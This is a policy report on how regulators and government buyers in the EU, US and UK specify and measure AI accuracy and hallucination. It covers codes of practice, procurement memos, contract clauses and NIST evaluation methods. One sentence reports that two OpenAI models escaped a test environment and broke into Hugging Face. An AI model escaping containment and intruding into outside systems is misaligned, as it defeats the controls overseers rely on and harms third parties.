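Appendix 1 of the safety and security chapter lists sources of systemic risk that developers should consider, including a tendency to "hallucinate" and a "lack of performance reliability". It also lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither hallucination nor unreliability is among these four.

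For any other risk, the developer decides whether it is systemic. It has to list candidate risks, consider their nature and sources, and identify the ones that its model poses. A developer could reasonably argue that hallucination doesn't qualify, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small models hallucinate too. One could also argue that it does, because only a very widely used model could mislead millions of patients about the same drug. Risks to public health are among the types that signatories must consider, and false content is one of the examples.

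Even a developer that accepted this argument would set its own pass mark. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and explain why staying below a given tier is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four, the signatory may choose other criteria. It must also leave a safety margin, but the code doesn't specify how large. The code therefore contains no metric, test or pass mark for hallucination or reliability.

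### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires systemic risk evaluations to have three qualities, and the problems in the earlier sections illustrate each one.

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test as run. Agents that could look up the answers to the GAIA benchmark online had scores without it. The code's examples of good practice include large samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data.
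- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. The fraud software's 95.7% precision lacked it, because the test contained a far higher share of frauds than real use would. Developers can demonstrate this quality by documenting how the test differs from real use.
- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Developers can show it by having outsiders repeat the test or by giving the AI Office their data and code.

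These requirements would rule out many misleading figures, but they don't determine which figure to report. For example, recall and precision can both be valid and reproducible on the same test. The code's examples are optional, and the quick checks that developers run during training are exempt from Appendix 3. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected more detailed practices for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model helps people with a task, from the design of a test to its documentation.

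Appendix 3 also requires developers to draw out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it more computing time or better tools. This can require a different metric from the one an ordinary user needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' testing with this rule, mentions pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, which makes sense for weapons because an attacker can keep trying.

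Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. It has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (its pass@5 score) and a 0.03% chance of succeeding all five times. The code steers developers towards the first figure, which is useful to someone worried about misuse, rather than the second, which is useful to someone who needs the model to work every time.

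### Who picks the tests, and what "state of the art" demands

Developers choose their own measures under the code. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the code doesn't name any. It requires methods that suit the model and the risk, and gives examples that range from question sets to simulations and attacks by human testers.

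The methods must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This is stricter than the Commission's request for high-risk standards, where the state of the art doesn't necessarily include the latest research. But the code defines "best practice" as what the developers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods, so the companies under assessment help set the baseline that their methods must exceed. Developers must also record why they chose a method and give the AI Office their reasons on request.

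Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process or was on the market before the code. A developer can also skip it after searching early and finding nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

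When outside evaluators do take part, they must be financially independent of the developer, and the code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An outside team could use this access to publish a metric that the developer had left out, although the access is meant for assessing systemic risk.

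### What a buyer could learn about a signatory's model

Suppose the benefits office wants to build its chatbot on Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, which signed the whole code. The chairs cited the older Claude 4 Opus as an example of a model with systemic risk, so Fable presumably is one too. The code would then require three documents.

| Document | Who receives it | Evaluation results required |
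|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form, or equivalent | Some items go to companies building on the model, others to authorities on request | None |
| Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | All results relevant to systemic risks, with the scoring method |
| Summary of that report | The public, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | A high-level description |

These documents have to include a hallucination rate only if Anthropic treats hallucination as relevant to a systemic risk. The figures quoted earlier for Fable came from Artificial Analysis, which chose the questions, the metrics and the grading model. Anthropic can publish its own reliability figures, but it would then make all those choices itself. The office can't use the code to demand a particular figure, and its right to further information helps only if Anthropic has already measured what the office wants to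 know.

### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that signs the code identifies most of the risks, selects the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether its model has passed. The AI Office sees the results but depends heavily on what the developer discloses. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

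The office can do some checking using the Model Report, which must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. If the developer had graded 5% of answers wrongly, a sample of five would include at least one of them only 23% of the time. The office would need about 59 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The office can ask for more examples, but its staff then have to read them.

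The drafters deliberately left the choice of tests open. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had dropped key performance indicators, and the chairs warned that the final version would not contain any either. They wanted a code that would still suit the next generation of models, and a benchmark written into it, like one named in the Act, could soon have been out of date. They also wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", because companies can satisfy a poorly chosen number without achieving its purpose.

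This is a good argument against fixing the questions, but a weaker one against fixing the metrics that developers report. Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions in AA-Omniscience within a year and kept the same three metrics. The code could require every signatory to publish the shares of questions that its model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, on a test set that someone else updates. Those shares would still depend on the grader and the questions, but buyers could compare models tested in the same way.

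The chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. Any of these could introduce such a rule. A binding pass mark would be harder to justify because a general-purpose model has no single use.

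## What must a vendor prove to sell AI to a government?

The benefits office can't use the EU code of practice to demand a hallucination rate, but as a customer it can refuse to buy a model until the vendor supplies one. In December 2025 the White House told US federal agencies to use this buying power to require truthfulness in every new contract for a large language model. The American rules detail the documents a vendor must produce but give very little guidance on how to measure truthfulness.

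### Two memos from the budget office

Memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets general rules for how agencies buy AI. It replaced the previous administration's guidance and favours performance-based contracts, in which the buyer specifies the results it wants and leaves the method to the vendor. Agencies must also "communicate clear and specific requirements". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quoted that requirement to the government on behalf of companies that sell to it. M-25-22 doesn't name an accuracy metric or a pass mark, so each agency has to decide what a clear accuracy requirement would be.

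The second memo, M-26-04, is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and applies the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, to purchases of language models. Under the first, models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, they must be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas".

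Any call for bids or order issued after 11 December 2025 for a language model must include contract terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. Unless OMB extends it, the memo expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the EU AI Act starts to apply to the listed high-risk uses.

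### What a vendor has to hand over

Under M-26-04, agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer describes appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built the product, what risks it found and, often, how the model scored on benchmarks;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
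- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can request further information:

- what the developer did in training that affects "the factuality and grounding" of the answers, along with the standing instructions it gives the model, its content filters, any training outside the United States and any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators;
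- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions;
- the controls available to the agency, such as tools for comparing models or making a model cite its sources;
- any changes that a vendor has made to another company's model.

A vendor can satisfy the first list without showing that its model is accurate. The card often contains benchmark scores, but OMB does not specify which ones, and the developer chooses what to publish. Scores are a separate item only on the second list, which is optional. The memo's "minimum threshold" and "enhanced" threshold both refer to the amount of documentation.

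The agency must still get enough information to decide whether the model complies, and it should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can then lose the contract. But the agency has to decide for itself what counts as a violation.

Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of a larger software package, and OMB accepts that these sellers may have less information to hand over than the developer. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable.

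### What "truthful" leaves open

The memo doesn't specify what to check an answer against. It mentions both factuality, which concerns the world, and grounding, which concerns the sources the model was given, but doesn't rank them. In the benefits office's case, €90 is grounded in the outdated leaflet and €95 is factual because it is the current figure, so a vendor could call either answer truthful.

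The memo requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory", which describes the available evidence rather than the model's knowledge. A model should therefore acknowledge that historians disagree about the causes of many wars. Kalai's birthday is a settled fact, so this duty wouldn't apply to the model that invented three different dates for it. Those answers would break the duty to be truthful, but the memo doesn't explicitly require a model to admit that it doesn't know something other people do.

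A tester who follows the memo's suggestion to use both ambiguous and straightforward questions still has to choose a metric. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 100 questions of each kind.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions on which it admits uncertainty (of 100) | 90 | 70 |
| Straightforward questions on which it hedges needlessly (of 100) | 40 | 5 |
| Questions handled properly, share of all 200 | 75% | 82.5% |
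| Questions handled properly if one in ten is ambiguous | 63% | 92.5% |

The vendor of Model P can report that the model expresses uncertainty 90% of the time, compared with 70% for Model Q. But an office whose callers mostly ask simple questions would be much better off with Model Q.

There is no pass mark for truthfulness. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers on AA-Omniscience, but also far more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Argon. Neither model qualifies as truthful if that means never giving a false answer. If some false answers are allowed, somebody has to decide how many, and whether to give credit for right answers.

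OMB may have deliberately left these choices open, because the memo covers language models for every civilian purpose. It also excludes agencies' work on general methods for measuring AI, which is mostly a task for bodies such as NIST. Agencies therefore have to make these choices contract by contract.

### How the Department of Energy filled the gap

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows one agency's approach. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, but excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

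The office that wants the system must first assess the system's impact, including what bias testing and human oversight it needs. For high-impact systems, such as those that largely determine access to essential services, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing before the award. The call for bids should then include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds". The system must also undergo validation tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before anyone uses it.

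The letter improves on M-26-04 by adding a pass mark to the list of things a contract should contain, but it doesn't provide the figures or name a metric. Contracting officers specialize in purchasing, so they have to get both from the technical staff of the office that wants the system.

The letter comes with a standard clause that officers must insert in the contracts the letter covers. The memo requires a model to be truthful, but the clause requires only a system "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes, including "evaluation on appropriate benchmarks". Because the warranty covers processes, a company could honor it and still deliver a chatbot that often invents answers. As with Article 15 of the EU Act, the contractor is the first to interpret "appropriate".

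Other parts of the clause are stricter. If the government reports repeated inaccurate answers, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense. The contractor must also check every year that the system still complies and, on request, provide the methods and results of its accuracy and reliability benchmarks in fields relevant to the government's work. If it breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure for future bids or terminate the contract.

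The contractor carries out the yearly check, and the clause doesn't fix the number of questions, so the contractor has considerable influence over the result. If the required accuracy is 95% and the check uses 100 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 93% will pass about 29% of the time. If the contractor draws three separate sets of 100 questions and submits the best result, the chance of passing rises to 64%. With a single set of 1,000 questions, it falls below 1%.

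The clause addresses who writes the questions for bias tests, but its wording is garbled. The contractor must evaluate the system on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The phrase probably combines two drafts, one in which the vendor wrote the tests and the government approved them, and another in which the government wrote them. A contractor and a contracting officer could each cite it to claim the right to write the tests.

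### The purchasing agency's own tests

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government can use, proposed to test the models itself instead of relying on the vendor's evidence.

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. It would have required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. The government could have tested a system at any time with its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. Vendors would have had to provide the interfaces for running these tests automatically. The government would not have had to share the results or disclose its questions or methods.

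Two details of that draft would have made the results more informative than a vendor's marketing material. The tests would have run on the system as deployed and configured for government users, so the score would have reflected the product officials used rather than a developer's best version of the underlying model. The draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which vendors could not use for training, so the government could have reused its questions.

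GSA published a second draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found the draft milder than the first in most respects but stricter on the principles. It dropped the phrase "commercial efforts", so vendors had to "ensure" compliance. The government could still test without notice, and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it relied on the results to take action against the vendor.

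GSA's final clause is weaker. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking and lasts until the agency withdraws or codifies it. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, and officers may add it to existing ones. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reported that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

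| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful | Ensure that the model is truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy |
| Government tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Right to run automated assessments |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
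| Vendor's liability for decommissioning after termination | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The vendor's main duty no longer includes the word "truthful," but the government may still test for truthfulness. A vendor that made reasonable efforts and scored badly might not have broken the contract, yet the government could stop using its model. In practice, a passing score is whatever score leads an official to keep using the system. Will's account of the final text covers the right to test but not whether the government must disclose its benchmarks.

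The final wording on uncertainty is also awkward. Vendors must use reasonable efforts to make the model respond to factual questions and prioritize accuracy, "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." A strict reader could take the second "must" to make acknowledging uncertainty an absolute duty. Read literally, the sentence also places that duty on the contractor, not the model.

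Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that degrades "performance or truthfulness of outputs". Whether a change counts as degradation can depend on the metric. As with the hypothetical Model Y, a model's hallucination rate can rise even though it gives no more wrong answers. A vendor would then have something to report if it tracked the hallucination rate, but not if it tracked the share of wrong answers.

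### What the contractors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that nobody could meet an absolute duty to be truthful, because every current language model sometimes makes things up. The benchmark results support this. The June draft also required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours. A chatbot that gets 1% of 1,000 daily questions wrong gives ten false answers a day, and on a literal reading, the draft would have required the contractor to report each one it knew about. The coalition asked for a duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts". The final clause came close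 to that and limits the 72-hour rule to material violations.

That change removed an impossible standard, but a vendor can now point to its efforts whatever its error rate. For the neutrality principle, the coalition also suggested using objective, testable criteria or referring to an established evaluation framework. Applied to truthfulness, that suggestion would have given both sides a number to argue about, such as a maximum share of wrong answers on an agreed kind of question.

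The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, focused on the undisclosed tests. It wrote that under the June draft, a company might not learn how the government had tested its model until the government was already moving to terminate the contract. It also warned that agencies might interpret the principles differently and that methods could change with a new administration. It expected vendors to raise their prices to cover the risk, and small firms without large legal departments to suffer most. As evidence that arbitrary decisions were a danger, it cited the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which it had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

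The association accepted that the government might want to keep the exact questions secret, since companies could otherwise build models just to pass them. It asked for a general description of the benchmarks when the contract is signed, which the government could not change later, and for reasonable time to correct failures. The vendor would then know the metric but not the test set.

The coalition also complained that most contractors use or integrate a model that another company built. These contractors can document their own prompts and sample the system's answers, but they can't change the model's training or obtain test methods that its developer keeps private. The coalition proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved ones. The final clause requires "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, so the integrator still carries much of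 the responsibility.

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to the final text. The headline quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who was pleased that most references to the "unbiased AI principles" were gone. The clause no longer lists the principles, but vendors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly, though the shorter clause gave it less room than the drafts had.

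They are concerned partly about measurement. When officials choose the questions, the metric and the pass mark after the contract is signed, and can keep all three secret, a vendor cannot tell whether it failed on accuracy or was rejected for political reasons.

### Europe leaves a blank for the parties to fill

In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses that European public buyers can choose to use when buying AI. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover only matters specific to AI, so the parties attach them to an ordinary contract that covers price, liability and other general terms.

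The full version follows the EU AI Act closely. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the parties specify the levels and metrics in an annex for each purchase. The template has no default metric, test set or pass mark.

In practice, who completes the annex depends on expertise and timing. A grants agency that knows what it needs can write "at least 85% recall and at most 3% false positives" before it invites bids, and add that its own auditors will measure both on past applications. An agency without that knowledge will probably ask the supplier. The easiest way to complete the annex is then to copy the figures that the provider must already declare in its instructions for use, such as System A's 99%.

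A buyer whose contract annex sets a numerical target only has to show that the system missed it, and doesn't have to argue about what counts as "appropriate" under the Act. The buyer can also bind a supplier to these terms now, before the Act's high-risk requirements take effect.

### What UK guidance expects of the buyer

British guidance focuses on how officials should prepare a purchase. The government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement advise them to describe the problem they want to solve instead of specifying a product, assemble a team with varied expertise, and examine their data before they start. They also warn against "black box" algorithms, whose workings the buyer can't inspect, and against dependence on one vendor. The AI playbook of February 2025 adds that technical teams should work with their commercial colleagues from the beginning.

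None of this advice prescribes a metric or a score. A team that follows it well would probably choose good ones, because it would know what the system is for and what its own cases look like. For the benefits office, describing the problem might mean recording how many claimants call with questions, how often staff give wrong answers now, and what those mistakes cost. Those figures would help the office choose between a chatbot that guesses more often and one that refers more questions to staff. The guidance doesn't require a team to collect such figures, and vendors don't have to supply matching evidence about their products unless the team asks.

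Central government departments must also publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The department fills in a standard form, usually after it has chosen the tool, and can use the vendor's figures in the space for the model's performance. Outsiders can at least see which metric the department relied on, whereas M-26-04 does not guarantee this in the United States.

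### Who chooses the metric, the test set and the pass mark?

| | Metric | Test set | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Vendor or developer, unless the agency requests specific scores | Vendor or developer | None; the agency judges compliance |
| Department of Energy letter | Contracting officer for the threshold, contractor for the yearly check | Contractor for accuracy; unclear for bias | Contracting officer |
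| GSA's June draft | Government | Government, undisclosed unless used against the vendor | Government, not stated in advance |
| GSA's final clause | Government, in its own tests | Government, in its own tests | None stated; the government can suspend use at any time |
| EU model clauses | The parties, in an annex | The parties, if they specify one | The parties, in an annex |
| UK guidance | Left to the buyer | Left to the buyer | Left to the buyer |

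GSA is the only buyer here that explicitly reserves the choice of tests for itself, but it chooses them after the contract is signed. By then the agency can suspend or terminate the contract, but it has already chosen a winner. By contrast, if a buyer completes the EU annex before inviting bids, every bidder knows the target and the buyer can reject those that miss it.

M-26-04 allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in the call for bids. The disclosures may not help much if each vendor chooses which benchmark score to report. Bidders offering Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon could each truthfully claim first place on AA-Omniscience, because each model leads on a different metric. All three would have complied with the request for documents without giving the agency a way to rank them.

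## What have the public measurement institutes fixed?

Most recent work by NIST, the US measurement institute, covers how to run a test and report the result, rather than which metric an agency should use when three bidders each claim first place on a different one. NIST began measuring automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. In an older draft, it rejected the idea that "a single and meaningful" metric could measure all of AI, and said it could not study every application one by one.

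### Guidance that binds nobody by itself

Much of this guidance comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre in June 2025 to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The guidelines are voluntary, but if the benefits office's contract requires testing "in accordance with NIST AI 800-2", the office can enforce that document's practices as far as their wording allows.

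Anyone looking for the guidance should search for both CAISI and CAISSI. The centre appears under the second name in NIST's announcement of 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The extra letter probably comes from a September executive order telling agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", described in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The announcement invites comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift, meaning how much a system improves what people can do. For the benefits office, that might be the difference in error rates between staff who use the chatbot and staff who don't.

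### What the AI 800-2 draft asks of testers

NIST AI 800-2, released as a draft on 30 January 2026, covers benchmarks that software grades. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but also invited comments from procurement specialists and others who read test reports. Princeton University's comment goes through the draft's three stages practice by practice.

In the first stage, testers define their objective and then select benchmarks that meet it. This order makes it harder to pick a flattering test. If a vendor has written that it wants to know how often a chatbot misinforms claimants, it can't easily justify reporting only the share of right answers. But the vendor also writes the objective, so it could instead say that it wants to measure general knowledge.

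The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) found the same weak point when it applied the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers. It was looking for steering, the practice of directing buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, places "the highest-stakes decisions" in this first stage, because a well-run test with the wrong objective can miss the harm that matters most. NFHA asked NIST to make discrimination a required test objective wherever civil rights law applies, and to have testers record whether their benchmark could detect it.

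The draft's second stage covers the evaluation protocol. Testers should aim for results that are comparable across models and reflect real use, at a reasonable cost, and they should record their settings. A vendor may tune its prompts to get the best out of a model, which the draft calls performance optimisation. If it does this only for its own model and runs a competitor's with default prompts, the comparison is unfair, and readers could detect this only from the recorded settings.

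NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't distinguish consistent agents from erratic ones. They also asked NIST to list reliability as a separate objective, because the draft focuses on what models can do at all.

The third stage, on analysis and reporting, contains what may be the most useful practice for a buyer. It says testers should consider publishing the result for each question as well as the overall score. From a list of which answers were right, wrong or declined, a buyer can calculate the hallucination rate, the net score and the share of wrong answers, whichever of them the vendor chose to advertise. The draft also recommends reporting uncertainty and qualifying any claims, and describes the release of full transcripts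 as an emerging practice. But if a contract only requires a vendor to "consider" publishing the result for each question, the vendor can comply without publishing them.

In its letter, NFHA asked for advice on what to do with a system that does badly, which suggests there is none. It also pointed out that many automated tests use another AI model as the judge, and that nobody can repeat such a test if the developer withdraws that model. When NFHA checked results manually, it found hallucinations and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

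NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The international network's July 2026 guidance, which builds on that document, still cites the initial public draft. NIST also said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, though they may be subject to disclosure. Outsiders can therefore see what vendors asked for only if the vendors release their letters or someone obtains the comments.

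### One score, two error bars

A related document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), is final. It separates two quantities that testers often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been included.

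Suppose that testers put 100 questions, five times each, to two models that behave like the steady and erratic agents in the earlier example.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| 95% margin of error, benchmark accuracy | 0 points | ±4 points |
| 95% margin of error, generalized accuracy | ±9 points | ±4 points |

If the testers repeated the test with the same questions, the steady model would score exactly 70% again, so its benchmark accuracy isn't in doubt. But a different set of 100 questions might include 62 that it can answer, or 78. The erratic model's score depends on luck in the 500 attempts, and new questions would add no further uncertainty because all questions are equally hard for it.

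The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. With one attempt per question, it would give ±9 points for both models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, explains that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but tends to give too wide a range for benchmark accuracy. Extra attempts can narrow the range, as they do for the erratic model, but they don't help the steady model, which needs more questions.

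The distinction affects whether a model meets a pass mark. If a contract requires 65% on a named benchmark, the steady model clearly passes. If the contract instead requires 65% on "questions of this kind", its plausible range is 61% to 79%, so the vendor hasn't shown that it passes. The erratic model, at 66% to 74%, passes under either wording.

The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also matters for ranking bidders. A second steady model might score 76% by answering 16 questions that the first one fails and failing 10 that the first one answers. It is six points better on the benchmark, but on the wider set of questions it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 16 points better. NIST found pairs of real models whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly but whose generalized accuracy did not, so a vendor could truthfully claim a lead that might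 disappear with new questions.

Keller and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It requires more assumptions about the data but often gives narrower ranges. It can also distinguish consistent failures from erratic ones. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic puzzles, but they answered each table question more consistently, and the table questions varied more in difficulty.

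NIST lets testers choose between the two accuracies and asks only that they state which one they chose. Neither accuracy covers questions unlike those in the benchmark.

### NIST's blind tests

NIST does set the metric in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026. NIST keeps the test data secret from everyone who submits a model, so no developer can train on it. The *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, all of which involve interpreting images.

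| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curation of human genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the model's figures and the true ones, penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones. A detection cost function adds up misses and false alarms after weighting them by how serious each is. For the grants agency's 10,000 applications, it would compare System A's 100 missed frauds with System B's 10 missed frauds and 400 false alarms. If both errors have the same weight, System A has the better (lower) score, 100 to 410. If a miss has ten times the weight of a false alarm, System B does, 500 to 1,000. The order switches when a miss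 has about 4.4 times the weight of a false alarm, so whoever sets the weights can decide the ranking. In AITE, NIST provides the metrics and the scoring, so the vendor doesn't make that decision.

The publication rule also limits vendors, because NIST posts every submitted system's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it. A company can't have its model tested and then hide a bad score, but it can decline to take part because the programme is voluntary.

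There are few results so far. According to its road map, NIST (2026) started with scores from a single model, which the overview appears to list only as "Example Model 1". The evaluation period was due to open in August, under the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The first of four phases is limited to very few additional tests and models, but NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

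Even then, a good score would be limited evidence for a buyer. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, so a vendor could not reasonably cite a result on quantum dots to sell a benefits chatbot. The *FAQs* also state that NIST does not endorse any product.

AITE might be more useful to a buyer that supplies its own data. Organisations can submit a dataset and a task, and NIST tests leading models on it. The grants agency could in principle submit 10,000 past applications and find out how many frauds each model catches, without building a test laboratory. But NIST would first have to select the agency's dataset. In the early phases, it chooses datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects from them, and confidential claimants' files may not be easy to add.

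Other American tests give outsiders less information. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October the private company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help public agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with NIST's centre (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

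### A test that each organisation assembles

In August 2026, NIST published a draft that takes the opposite approach to AITE. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a four-stage method for assembling their own assessments from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever they want to measure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Comments closed on 6 October.

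*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests". This flexibility helps buyers. The benefits office could combine a set of real questions from claimants with a trial among its staff, and leave out irrelevant subjects such as quantum dots. But a vendor could also use the method to choose tests that favour its own product. Two vendors who each report a TEVV-Athlon may have no tests in common, unlike decathletes, who all compete in the same ten events.

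The draft does warn against chasing a score. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. A developer that optimises a system for one benchmark may learn little about how it will perform in real use. This is one reason NIST might hesitate to name an official benchmark.

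### Ten governments agree on method

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed on a list of practices in February 2026 and completed their first guidance document around a July meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. One of the American centre's own aims in taking part is to promote practices that "reflect American values".

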